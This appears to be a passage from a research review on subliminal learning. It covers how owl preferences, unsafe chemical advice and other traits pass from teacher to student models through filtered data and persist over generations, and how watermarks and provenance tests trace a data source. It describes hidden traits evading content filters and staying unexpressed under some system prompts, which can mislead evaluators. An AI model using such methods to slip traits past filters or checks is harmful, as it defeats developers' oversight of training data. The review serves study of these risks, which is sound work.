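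A trait may pass to the student even when the filter selects for its opposite. In *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a system of AI agents designed and ran a test of this. The agents trained a model to give unsafe advice about laboratory chemicals, used GPT-4o to keep only its safe answers, and trained a student on those. The student gave unsafe answers to 48.6 percent of test questions, compared with 18.3 percent for a student of an ordinary teacher. In a second test, an image model that preferred bananas produced pictures of fruit, and a filter removed all those showing bananas. When asked for its favourite fruit, a student trained on the remaining pictures drew a banana 25.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.1 percent for the control. Filter errors are less likely to explain the banana result, because bananas are easier to detect than subtly dangerous advice.

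### How clean data can carry a trait

All these filters judge items one at a time, but the trait can lie in how often ordinary items appear. Suppose that loving owls raises the share of one particular number in a teacher's lists from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. A single list of eight numbers then gives almost no evidence about the teacher, but 10,000 lists together favour the correct teacher over a neutral one by odds of about 50 to 1 on average. A filter that accepts all well-formed lists leaves this difference in frequency unchanged.

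That explains how the data can contain information about the teacher, but not why a student that learns to imitate number lists starts to like owls. Cloud and colleagues partly explain this by proving that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's training objective.

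A simplified version shows why. Let $d$ be the small change in weights that made the base model love owls. Near the base model, this changes the output on number prompts by about $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each weight. The student starts at the base model and reduces the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Its first step is $\eta J^\top J d$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and the overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

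$$d\cdot(\eta J^\top J d) = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

The student therefore moves partly in the direction that made the teacher love owls, or not at all. The weights that change also determine what the student says about animals, so it can acquire the preference too. If the student starts from a different base model, most of the difference between its output and the teacher's comes from the difference between the two base models, and nothing guarantees that training moves the student in that direction.

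Experiments show that whether a student picks up a trait depends partly on its base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trained students on number lists from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, that favored cats. Students with the same base model named cats 67.7 percent of the time, up from 2.0 percent. For students built on four other sizes of Qwen2.5, the change ranged from a drop of 3.7 percentage points to a rise of 0.7. Cloud's team also found some transfer between different models that behaved alike, and a study by Aden-Ali and others suggests that ordinary language can transfer a trait when number lists do not. So a mixture of unrelated models on the web offers some protection, but it may not be complete.

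### A steering vector or an artefact of low-rank training?

The proof covers one small step, while real training takes many large ones. Researchers disagree about what happens in practice.

Blank and colleagues explain the effect by a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They computed it by averaging the difference between a model's activations when told to love cats and its activations under a neutral instruction. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote number lists, the students acquired almost none of the preference, even though the teacher was still told to love cats. The students did acquire it when the teacher was given the vector instead of the instruction.

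The students had learned a similar vector. Replacing their activations along that direction with those of the base model removed more than half of the trait. On this account, the vector affects both the model's statements about cats and, in ways specific to that model, the numbers it writes. The filter removes the statements about cats, and the student reconstructs the vector from the numbers.

The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Among 16 animals, students picked up a preference for most of those whose vectors could change the base model's stated preference, and for none of the four whose vectors had no effect. Even random vectors passed from teacher to student, though they produced no recognisable trait.

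Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, put the emphasis on the training method. LoRA is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them, and a setting called the rank limits how complex that correction can be. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students at many ranks and counted how often they named the teacher's animal:

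| Teacher's animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 10.6% | 1.2% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 21.4% | 2.1% |

The effect is strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank that differs between animals, and it disappears when training can change all the weights freely. Nief and colleagues conclude that it is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings.

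The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Blank's team also saw no transfer of animal preferences when it trained all the weights, and found that students then learned the steering vector more weakly. Nief's team found that, at ranks below 64, the strongest single direction in the learned correction recovered most of the effect, roughly as the steering-vector account predicts. Their results do conflict on plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm. It worked about as well as the usual algorithm for Nief's team, but failed for Blank's team even when they matched the final training loss.

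"Artefact" is too strong a description of the effect in general, because Cloud's team also found it in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. A student trained to imitate only three extra outputs, which had no assigned meaning, classified more than half of the digits correctly, compared with a tenth for guessing. Blank and colleagues reproduced this with full training and plain gradient descent, and their steering-vector account did not explain it. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the strong GPT-4.1 results don't resolve this question. The evidence for open language models so far comes from low-rank fine-tuning, so it does not show that hidden traits survive pretraining in the same way.

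### Ten generations of number lists

All of these experiments stopped after one student. In an August 2026 review, Xie and Hu wrote that it was worth testing whether such traits last through repeated training. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues then ran the loop for ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B, called teachers, on 90 short exchanges in which every answer mentioned owls. They gave each teacher 30,000 prompts that listed a few random numbers and asked for eight more. The filter kept only answers made of digits, spaces and simple punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the base model on every answer that passed, using LoRA at rank 16, and that copy then generated the number lists for training the next fresh copy. Only the teachers were trained on text about owls.

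Vo and colleagues measured the trait in two ways. They asked each model in a lineage 20 questions that called for choosing an animal, three times each (15 times for the untrained base model), and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. They also measured how far training had shifted the model's activations in the direction that owl training shifts them. If $h$ stands for the activations just before the model answers, the measure is

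$$\pi = \hat v\cdot\left(h_{\text{student}} - h_{\text{base}}\right).$$

They scored each lineage using the direction $\hat v$ taken from the teachers of the other two, so that no lineage was compared with itself. The values below are for layer 24 of 28, as a share of the teacher's value.

All three teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6 percent in the first generation and 21.1 percent in the tenth. In that tenth generation, the three lineages ranged from 18 to 25 percent. The untrained base model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers. The internal measure fell to about 0.75 after one step and was still 0.575 after ten.

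The mention rates can be converted to bits by assuming that a lineage is equally likely to start from an owl-loving teacher or a neutral one. One answer from the teacher is enough to tell which, so it carries 1 bit. An answer from the first generation carries about 0.36 bits on average, and one from the tenth about 0.11. The information about the teacher declines, as it must along a chain of copies, but a filter that admits only numbers has not removed it by the tenth generation.

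For comparison, Vo and colleagues ran a lineage that started from an untouched copy of the base model. After two generations, its students never mentioned owls and had an internal reading close to zero, so training on numbers does not produce the trait by itself.

Another lineage started from an owl-loving teacher that mostly answered the number prompts with text. Only 444 of its 30,000 answers passed the filter, and its students did not express the trait. Their internal readings were still 15 to 18 percent of their teacher's under the usual instructions, so a positive reading alone does not show that a model will express the trait.

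That failed lineage also shows that a filter can block a trait without detecting it, by leaving too little data to pass the trait on. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed. All eight mentioned owls every time, but the share of their answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. To test the effect of quantity, the team randomly selected 444 lists from a teacher whose trait did transfer. Students trained on only these lists mentioned owls in 3.9 percent of answers, compared with 36.7 percent for a student trained on the full set. (These figures come from a different set of questions, on which the base model mentioned owls in 2.5 percent of answers.) A developer could undo this protection by generating more lists.

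The choice of seeds also limits what we can conclude from the decay rates. Vo and colleagues chose one of the three successful lineages in advance, but chose the other two because so many of their teachers' answers passed the filter. The results show that a hidden trait can last for ten generations, but not how long it lasts for a typical teacher.

Counting the word "owl" may also miss part of what passes on. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared 30 possible answers for each teacher and found that in 75.3 percent of cases, some other answer gained more in the student than the teacher's preferred one. A teacher that favoured emerald, for example, could make its student favour green. Vo and colleagues found that 12 of 360 answers from later generations expressed a preference for another species, while none of 960 comparison answers did. Over many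 generations, a trait might drift to a neighbouring one, much as noise can turn one valid code word into another, but nobody has tracked this.

### A loss that slows down

In the coin line, each copy multiplied the correlation by the same factor. If a hidden trait behaved that way, each generation would keep a constant share of the previous generation's trait. The test has to start at generation 1, because the training data change from owl text to numbers in the first step.

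The trait fails this test because its decline slowed. The internal measure kept an average of 95.5 percent of its value per generation between generations 1 and 5, and 98.5 percent between generations 5 and 10. At a constant 95.5 percent, it would have fallen to about 0.49 by generation 10 instead of 0.575. The decline in owl mentions also slowed, from 86 percent kept per generation to 93 percent. A constant 86 percent would have left them at 14 percent instead of 21, but with 60 answers per model, these rates are too noisy to determine the shape of the curve.

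Vo and colleagues found that the internal readings closely follow a power law, falling in proportion to $k^{-0.11}$ at generation $k$. They fitted it to generations 1 to 7, and it predicted the last three almost exactly. Under this law, the readings fall by about 7 percent each time the number of generations doubles, so the trait fades more and more slowly but never stops fading.

A curve that levels off at a floor fits nearly as well. The last column below shows an illustrative curve that falls towards 0.56, closing a quarter of the remaining gap each generation. Its values were chosen to match generations 1, 5 and 10.

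| Generation | Measured | Constant 95.5% per step | Power law | Floor at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.587 | 0.54 | 0.589 | 0.586 |
| 9 | 0.583 | 0.52 | 0.582 | 0.579 |
| 10 | 0.575 | 0.49 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 30 | | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 100 | | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The power-law curve and the curve with a floor differ by at most 0.01 in the first ten generations shown, and by 0.11 at generation 100. Ten generations are enough to reject a constant rate of fading, but not to distinguish a trait that slowly disappears from one that stays forever. For owl mentions, Vo and colleagues found that a curve with a floor of 23 percent fitted slightly better than one without. However, mentions had already dropped below that floor by the tenth generation, and they treat the floor only as a hypothesis.

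Restarting every generation from the same base model may explain the slowdown. Return to the simplified student, and let it take $T$ small steps instead of one. It then keeps a share

$$r_i = 1-(1-\eta s_i)^T$$

of the teacher's change in direction $i$, where $s_i$ measures how strongly a change in that direction shows up in number lists. Because every student starts from the same base model, these shares are the same in every generation, and $r_i^{\,n}$ remains after $n$ of them. Directions that leave no trace in the numbers vanish in the first step. Directions that show up strongly are copied almost perfectly each time.

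If some parts of a trait are copied better than others, the trait fades quickly at first and more slowly later, as the poorly copied parts drop out. For example, if each step keeps 99 percent of one half of the trait and 80 percent of the other half, the first step keeps 89.5 percent of the total and the tenth keeps 96.6 percent of what is left. The trait eventually dies out unless at least one part is kept in full at every step.

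Vo and colleagues did not test this picture, and it leaves out sampling noise. They do note that each generation takes an imitation step from a shared starting point, which favours positive retention but doesn't determine its limit. If this picture is right, retraining can still be compared to a noisy channel, but not to one with a single error rate. Fading in a coin line would slow down in the same way if some parts of the message were easier to copy than others, and which parts lasted longest would depend on the copyists as well as the message.

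### When the system prompt is missing

A system prompt is the standing instruction a model receives before the user's question. Every generation was trained with Qwen's default prompt, which introduces the model as a helpful assistant made by Alibaba. When Vo and colleagues left the prompt blank, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but their internal readings remained positive on all 20 questions, at about 27 percent of their teachers' readings under the same condition. With a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, the students mentioned owls in 3 of 180 answers.

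The students' mentions of owls depended on the prompt from the first generation. Without the prompt, first-generation students mentioned owls in only 2 of 180 answers, while the teachers still did so in about 80 percent. Nief and colleagues had found the same dependence in single students. The rate for their rank-64 owl students fell from 21.4 percent to 1.0 percent when the prompt was blank. Switching on the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, and switching it on everywhere else recovered very little.

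Vo and colleagues checked whether the silent students still carried something that could produce the trait. They took the average difference in activations between a tenth-generation student and the base model, and added it to the base model while it answered with a blank system prompt. The base model then mentioned owls in 18.9 percent of answers, while the same procedure with the two comparison lineages produced no owls. The added difference had to be nearly as large as the activations themselves, so the result does not mean that the students were close to mentioning owls. But a developer who tested them only with a blank system prompt would have wrongly concluded that the trait was gone.

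### What separates decay, persistence and growth

A lineage can also pass on a trait that is visible in its training text, unlike the traits hidden in number lists. Roe and colleagues studied seven visible traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness and contempt for humanity. They tested preference training, where continuing from the previous cycle's weights made a large difference, and two forms of plain imitation, one on chat answers and one on free-standing documents. The imitation runs usually restarted from the same base model each cycle. The team counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score on a scale of 1 to 100 was at least 15 points above that of the first trait-bearing model.

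With documents, this happened in 12 of 270 trials. In the examples Roe and colleagues show for their largest model, the trait grew when each generation trained on only 30 documents, and held steady or faded when each trained on more. With chat answers, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples and faded to almost nothing when it had trained on 26. Ten repeats of the 24-example run, using the same first model and new random seeds, all failed to reproduce the growth. For sycophancy, five of ten repeats reproduced it. When the team also retrained the first model, no repeat did.

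When a trait grows only with tiny samples and particular random seeds, the growth looks like drift. In most of these cases, the growth also damaged the text, and one lineage ended up producing little except lucky emojis. Larger samples made the traits steadier. With 250 or 1,000 chat answers per generation, "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone, kept roughly the same strength and could last for at least 20 generations.

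A simple model accounts for most of this. Let $d_k$ be the strength of a trait in generation $k$ relative to the base model. Imitation from a fresh start passes on a fraction $r$ of $d_k$, where $r$ is at most 1 apart from chance. Roe's preference training rewards whatever distinguishes the latest model's answers from the original model's. Suppose this shifts the trait in the next model by $g d_k$.

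| Training method | Next generation's trait | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, restarting from the base model | $r\,d_k$ | Fades if $r<1$, persists if $r=1$ |
| Preference training, restarting from the base model | $g\,d_k$ | Grows only if $g>1$ |
| Preference training, continuing from the last weights | $(1+g)\,d_k$ | Grows for any $g>0$ |

With $g = 0.1$, a restarted lineage loses nine-tenths of the trait in one generation, while a continued one has 2.6 times the original amount after ten. Real traits can't grow forever, so the multipliers must eventually change. But the pattern fits the experiments, in which continued preference training amplified traits across a wide range of settings. With restarts, traits grew only when Roe and colleagues combined a large dataset with a learning rate that stayed high throughout, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

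This growth is also harder to notice. In many of the continued runs, the grading model still rated the answers as coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. They used small datasets and 12 test questions per trait, so their results may not apply to training at a large laboratory's scale.

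The verifier can also exert a lasting push. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of numbers or invented syllables. A judge, usually a copy of the same base model with a favourite animal, scored each list by the probability it assigned to it, and training favoured lists with above-average scores. The small models received no text from the judge. Kim and Choi compared pairs of runs that differed only in the judge's favourite animal to isolate the effect of that preference.

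In 17 of 48 combinations of model, trait and list type, the student's preference shifted towards the judge's animal. When the team removed the part of the scores that differed between the two judges, the shift disappeared. The shift was small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by a few percent, and in several combinations the animals that students named did not measurably change. But the runs lasted only 80 training steps, and a filter's slight preference can compound when the loop repeats. Judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers also passed those tendencies on to the students' answers.

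These judges gave graded scores, and a filter that only accepts or rejects would pass on less information. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. That is a reason to choose a verifier with a different base model, even if it is no more accurate. However, a transfer too small to detect could still accumulate over many generations.

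## Can the origin of training data still be traced after several generations?

Vo and colleagues could trace a love of owls through ten generations because they knew which teacher each lineage started from and what to look for. Someone without that knowledge has two ways to find out where a late-generation model's training data came from. They can look for a record, such as a label, a signed statement attached to a file, or a developer's log of which model wrote which batch, or they can infer the origin from evidence in the text or the model itself.

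### Records kept beside the data

A record of the data's origin doesn't have to pass through training, because the developer copies it from file to file. Local correction can preserve this record because digital storage adds redundant bits and repairs errors before they build up. A developer can also store a hash, a short number computed from the file that almost certainly changes if any bit does. A log entry naming the model that generated a batch can therefore stay the same after a thousand copies.

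Records fail because people strip them or never make them. Pasting a paragraph into a web page leaves its metadata behind, and most web text never had any. The gaps accumulate over generations. If developers have an independent 90 percent chance of logging each model's parent, only 35 percent of ten-generation lineages will have a complete record. A reader can see that a record is missing, whereas a wrong note in the coin line looked just like a right one. But a missing label isn't evidence that a human wrote the text, and a valid signature proves who made a statement, not that it is true.

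### Watermarks that leave a mark on the next model

A text watermark is a pattern in word choice that someone with a secret key can detect. In a common design, the key and the last few tokens determine a pseudorandom part of the vocabulary, called the "green list", and the generator makes green tokens more likely. If the list covers a quarter of the vocabulary, 100 tokens of ordinary text contain about 25 green ones, give or take four, so 50 would be very strong evidence of a watermark.

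In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found that such a pattern can survive training. They used Llama-2-chat-7B to generate 100,000 watermarked instructions with answers, then fine-tuned a student model, the older Llama-1-7B, on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked text. The student has no key, but it learns that certain tokens tend to follow certain pairs of tokens. It learns this only for pairs it has seen, so the usual detector finds little in its output. The team instead fed watermarked text through the student and checked how often its predicted next token was green.

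With 5 percent of the training text watermarked, the p-value was below 1 in 100,000. The p-value is the probability of evidence at least this strong if the student had never trained on watermarked text. The team did not need the student's actual training texts to run the test. When they could see only the student's answers and not its probabilities, about 10 percent of the training text had to be watermarked.

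In another test, a second round of fine-tuning on human text weakened the evidence, raising the p-value from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reported that student models lose a learned watermark when fine-tuned on normal text. The two findings are compatible because a pattern too weak to detect in ordinary output can still be detected across thousands of predictions.

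How well a watermark survives depends on how often it repeats. Sander and colleagues varied the number of preceding tokens that determine the green list:

| Preceding tokens used | Typical p-value, 100 tokens of the training text | Typical p-value, 30,000 tokens from the student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-8.6}$ | $10^{-43.7}$ |
| 2 | $10^{-6.4}$ | $10^{-10.2}$ |
| 4 | $10^{-6.7}$ | $10^{-1.4}$ |

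If a single token determines the list, the student sees the same list many times and learns it. If four tokens determine it, most combinations come up too rarely for the student to learn their lists. Outsiders can also work out a pattern that recurs often, so a watermark that is easier to learn is harder to keep secret. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off for robots. A watermark hidden in the random noise behind a robot's movements could no longer be detected after a student imitated those movements. A cruder one, which pushed the robot the same way whenever it was in the same state, remained partly detectable.

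Filtering for correct answers doesn't remove a watermark. In *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems under three watermarks. The team kept only finished, correct solutions without long repetitions, and dropped problems that the student model could already solve. Only 40 to 48 percent of the solutions passed, but the team still detected all three watermarks in the student models trained on them. One of the three was SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini. According to *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude.

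Image watermarks can also survive retraining. In *BitMark for Infinity*, Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two image models on 1,000 watermarked pictures and detected the watermark in 99.7 and 98.9 percent of the models' output pictures, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent on unmarked pictures. For another image watermark, *SERUM* (2026) reports detection rates between 52 and 97 percent at the same false-alarm rate, depending on which model was trained and how.

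All of these studies tested only one generation. None used a student's output to train another student, so they don't measure the rate of loss per generation.

A verifier's scores can also leave a mark, as they did in Kim and Choi's experiments. Li and colleagues did this deliberately with a grader that raised or lowered scores by 5 percent of the scale depending on an incidental feature of the answer, such as the style of quotation marks. After training, the favoured feature was 6 to 65 percentage points more common in the students' correct answers than in those of students with an unmarked grader. In a test with several features at once, the team detected all eight marked students and wrongly flagged none of 40 other models. This work also covers only one generation, and the method identifies the data's grader rather than its origin.

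### A mark that grew over three generations

The closest thing to a watermark test over several generations came from a software setting. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) ran a filtered loop in which a model continued 4,200 Wikipedia passages, a quality filter kept half of the results, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on that half. They generated the text with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. If a developer sets one random seed for a whole batch, vLLM uses the same random numbers for every prompt. Some words then appear at the same position in many unrelated texts, much like a watermark without a key.

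For one of their models, StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of distinct four-word phrases changed as follows:

| Random numbers | First batch | After three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all prompts, same every generation | 98.1% | 15.2% |
| Same for all prompts, new every generation | 98.1% | 95.5% |
| Different for each prompt, same every generation | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Different for each prompt, new every generation | 99.9% | 99.9% |

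In the first row, training raised the probability of the words that the random numbers had selected, and reusing those numbers then favoured the same words again. By the third generation, one phrase appeared in nearly every text. The model had also learned the phrase, since it still opened 46 percent of its texts that way when Liu and Han gave it separate random numbers for each prompt.

This mark lasted because the sampler reapplied it in every generation, so the experiment does not show that a watermark applied once would last. A developer who watermarks every generation with the same key would also have difficulty telling from a positive test whether an earlier watermark had lasted. The repeated phrases provide no information about the original data either, because models that share a tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens) wrote the same words under the same seed. Lineages from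 two different archives could therefore end up with the same phrases.

### Tests of descent and of training data

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs no watermark. It uses two models' weights to tell whether their training began from separate random starting points, and it correctly identified every related pair among 21 open models. But the test is a poor guide to where training data came from. If every generation restarts from the same base model, all the models share a starting point whatever they trained on. If each generation starts from scratch, the models count as independent even when one generated all the training data for the next.

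*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training data to test whether one model derives from another. A language model predicts text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. Since developers usually shuffle the data at random, an unrelated model should show no such trend. The correlation between training order and prediction quality is only 0.001 to 0.1, but over a million examples even 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero. The team tested more than 40 further-trained versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models, and obtained p-values of at most $10^{-8}$ for all but six.

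The order test also revealed an error in the documentation for one Pythia model. The documentation lists a training set without duplicates, but the test pointed to the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$.

These descendants inherited their ancestor's weights, so the experiment does not cover any generations of retraining on output. But generated text contains some trace of training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues could recognise a small model's writing from as few as 320 tokens by comparing the model with copies whose last stage of training used reshuffled data. The test lost its power once the model was trained further on about 1 percent as many documents as in its original training. The team did not test whether the trace carries over to a new model trained on such text.

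A data owner can also mark the data before a model is trained on it. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) add passages about an invented entity to the training data and later ask the model about it. The passages read like ordinary text, so a filter that looks for odd strings should not catch them, although a verifier that checks facts might. The paper tests models trained directly on the passages, but not successors trained on those models' output.

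Another approach tries to identify the teacher model whose outputs were used to train a student. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares a student with an earlier checkpoint of the same model and looks for the candidate teacher whose text is more probable under the student than under the checkpoint. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) covers twelve public descendants of two models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its method correctly picked R1 from ten candidates for all twelve, although ten of the descendants had been trained further without any new R1 text.

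An older method did equally well on mathematics when it compared the descendants with the base model from before the R1 training. When it compared them with the model from just after that training, it was right for only three of the twelve. The method therefore depended on having a record of the right base model.

Both papers test one step of training on a teacher's answers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* leaves open what happens if one model writes the data and another rewrites it before training. A similar question arises at every generation of a lineage after the first, because the text comes directly from the latest model but ultimately from an older source.

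### Reconstructing a source from many descendants

A trace that is faint in one descendant might become clear across many. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2023), in *Rational Disagreement and the Fragility of Social Learning*, analyze this for chains of people who relay a yes-or-no message. Each person turns a 0 into a 1 with probability $\mu_{01}$ and a 1 into a 0 with probability $\mu_{10}$, and passes the message on with probability $p$. A learner hears the last message from each of $n$ independent chains of length $T$.

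With $M = 1-\mu_{01}-\mu_{10}$, the true answer shifts the share of 1s among the surviving messages by $M^T$. About $np^T$ messages survive, so the random error in that share is on the order of $1/\sqrt{np^T}$. The shift stands out once $n$ is well above

$$\frac{1}{p^T M^{2T}} .$$

This threshold is sharp in long chains. As $T$ increases, the learner becomes certain of the truth if the number of chains grows faster than the formula, but ends up knowing nothing if the number grows more slowly.

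The formula gives 57 for the coin line with a 1 percent error rate, no lost notes and 100 copies. If 57 separate lines start from Anna's flip, most of the final notes match it about 84 percent of the time. With 570 lines, most match it 99.9 percent of the time.

This works only if the learner knows how the two error rates compare. Suppose each line is 300 copies long. If the coin showed heads and both error rates are exactly 1 percent, 50.1 percent of the final notes read "heads". The share is also 50.1 percent if the coin showed tails and the rates are 1.005 percent towards heads and 0.995 percent towards tails. Even with infinitely many lines, the learner can't tell these two cases apart. Jackson and colleagues prove that with any such uncertainty about the ratio, however slight, a learner's beliefs return to where they started as the lines get longer, no matter how fast the number of lines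 grows.

Something similar should hold for models. Suppose that 1,000 unfiltered lineages start independently from the first school's archive. Each eventually ends on one sum, which has a 0.9 probability of being single-digit because 90% of the archive's sums are. Counting the lineages that end on single-digit sums therefore gives an estimate of the archive's proportions to within about one percentage point. If a filter with a slight, unknown preference for single-digit sums is added, the count rises, and we can't tell from the count whether the filter or the archive was responsible.

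The lineages must also be independent. If they all branch from one first model, their combined output can't contain more information about the archive than that model did, by the data processing inequality. Jackson and colleagues point out that receiving messages through chains of different known lengths helps, because the learner can then see how messages change with distance. For models, this means knowing each model's generation, which is easiest to learn from a record.

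### What knowing the origin is worth

For distributional fidelity, it can be enough to know which items humans made, so that a trainer can keep them or give them more weight. Kanabar and Gastpar (2026), in *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation*, calculate how much this knowledge helps when a share $\alpha$ of a batch of $n$ items comes from humans and the rest from the previous model. If the trainer knows which items are human, the batch is as informative about the original proportions as $n\alpha$ human samples. If not, it is usually only as informative as about $n\alpha^2$. With a human share of 1 percent, a difference in the original proportions changes the batch's proportions by only a hundredth as much, and the information in each item falls with the square of that change.

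A detector's verdicts lie somewhere in between. Kanabar and Gastpar treat them as the true labels sent through a noisy channel. If the detector is wrong equally often in both directions, their formula gives these values for 100 human items, apart from constant factors:

| Detector's error rate | Mixed into a batch of 10,000 | Mixed into a batch of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1 | 0.1 |
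| 5% | 15 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 50 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 50 |
| No errors | 100 | 100 |

As generated text replaces human text, the detector must misclassify an ever smaller share of generated text as human, or its results lose most of their value.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, used a detector to select training data over nine rounds of retraining. They tested two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which continued passages from Wikipedia. Every generation restarted from the same base model. The training pool mixed unlabelled human and generated text. A detector trained on the output of 27 other models estimated the probability $q$ that each text was machine-generated, and the team sampled the training set with weights proportional to $(1-q)^{b}$.

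They set $b$ to about 7.5 to correct for the detector's tendency to label too much text as machine-made. This makes the selection strict. A text with a 10 percent probability of being machine-made gets about 84 times the weight of one with a 50 percent probability.

In one condition, the pool was about one-third human text, one-third output from the latest model and one-third older output. Perplexity on real Wikipedia text, where lower is better, changed as follows:

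| Model and sampling method | First model | Last model, whole pool | Last model, weighted by detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 50 likeliest tokens only | 29.2 | 31.3 | 29.5 |
| GPT-2, unrestricted | 29.3 | 31.8 | 29.7 |
| SmolLM2, 50 likeliest tokens only | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.5 |
| SmolLM2, slightly reduced randomness | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.6 |

Weighting removed between 56 and 90 percent of the increase. When half of the pool was human text, the weighted models did better than models trained on the human text alone. Drayson and colleagues take this as a sign that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. Longer training may also explain part of the improvement, because the weighted training sets were 1.5 times the size of the pool and could repeat a text up to ten times.

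The detector was right about 95 percent of the time on familiar kinds of text and 86 percent on unfamiliar ones. By Kanabar and Gastpar's formula, a detector with a 14 percent error rate provides about 66 percent of the value of a perfect one when a third of the pool is human-written, but only 5 percent when a hundredth is. We can therefore conclude little from the experiment about pools in which human text is rare.

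When the detector mistakes human writing for machine output, that writing gets less weight. This bias couldn't compound here because the team used the original human articles in every generation. But a loop that relied on the detector to find human text would keep losing writing that resembles machine output.

Generated text is also harder to detect when the loop keeps it close to human writing. In the unweighted loop, generated text became easier to detect as it grew less like human writing. Records and watermarks avoid this problem because they don't depend on generated text being worse than human text.
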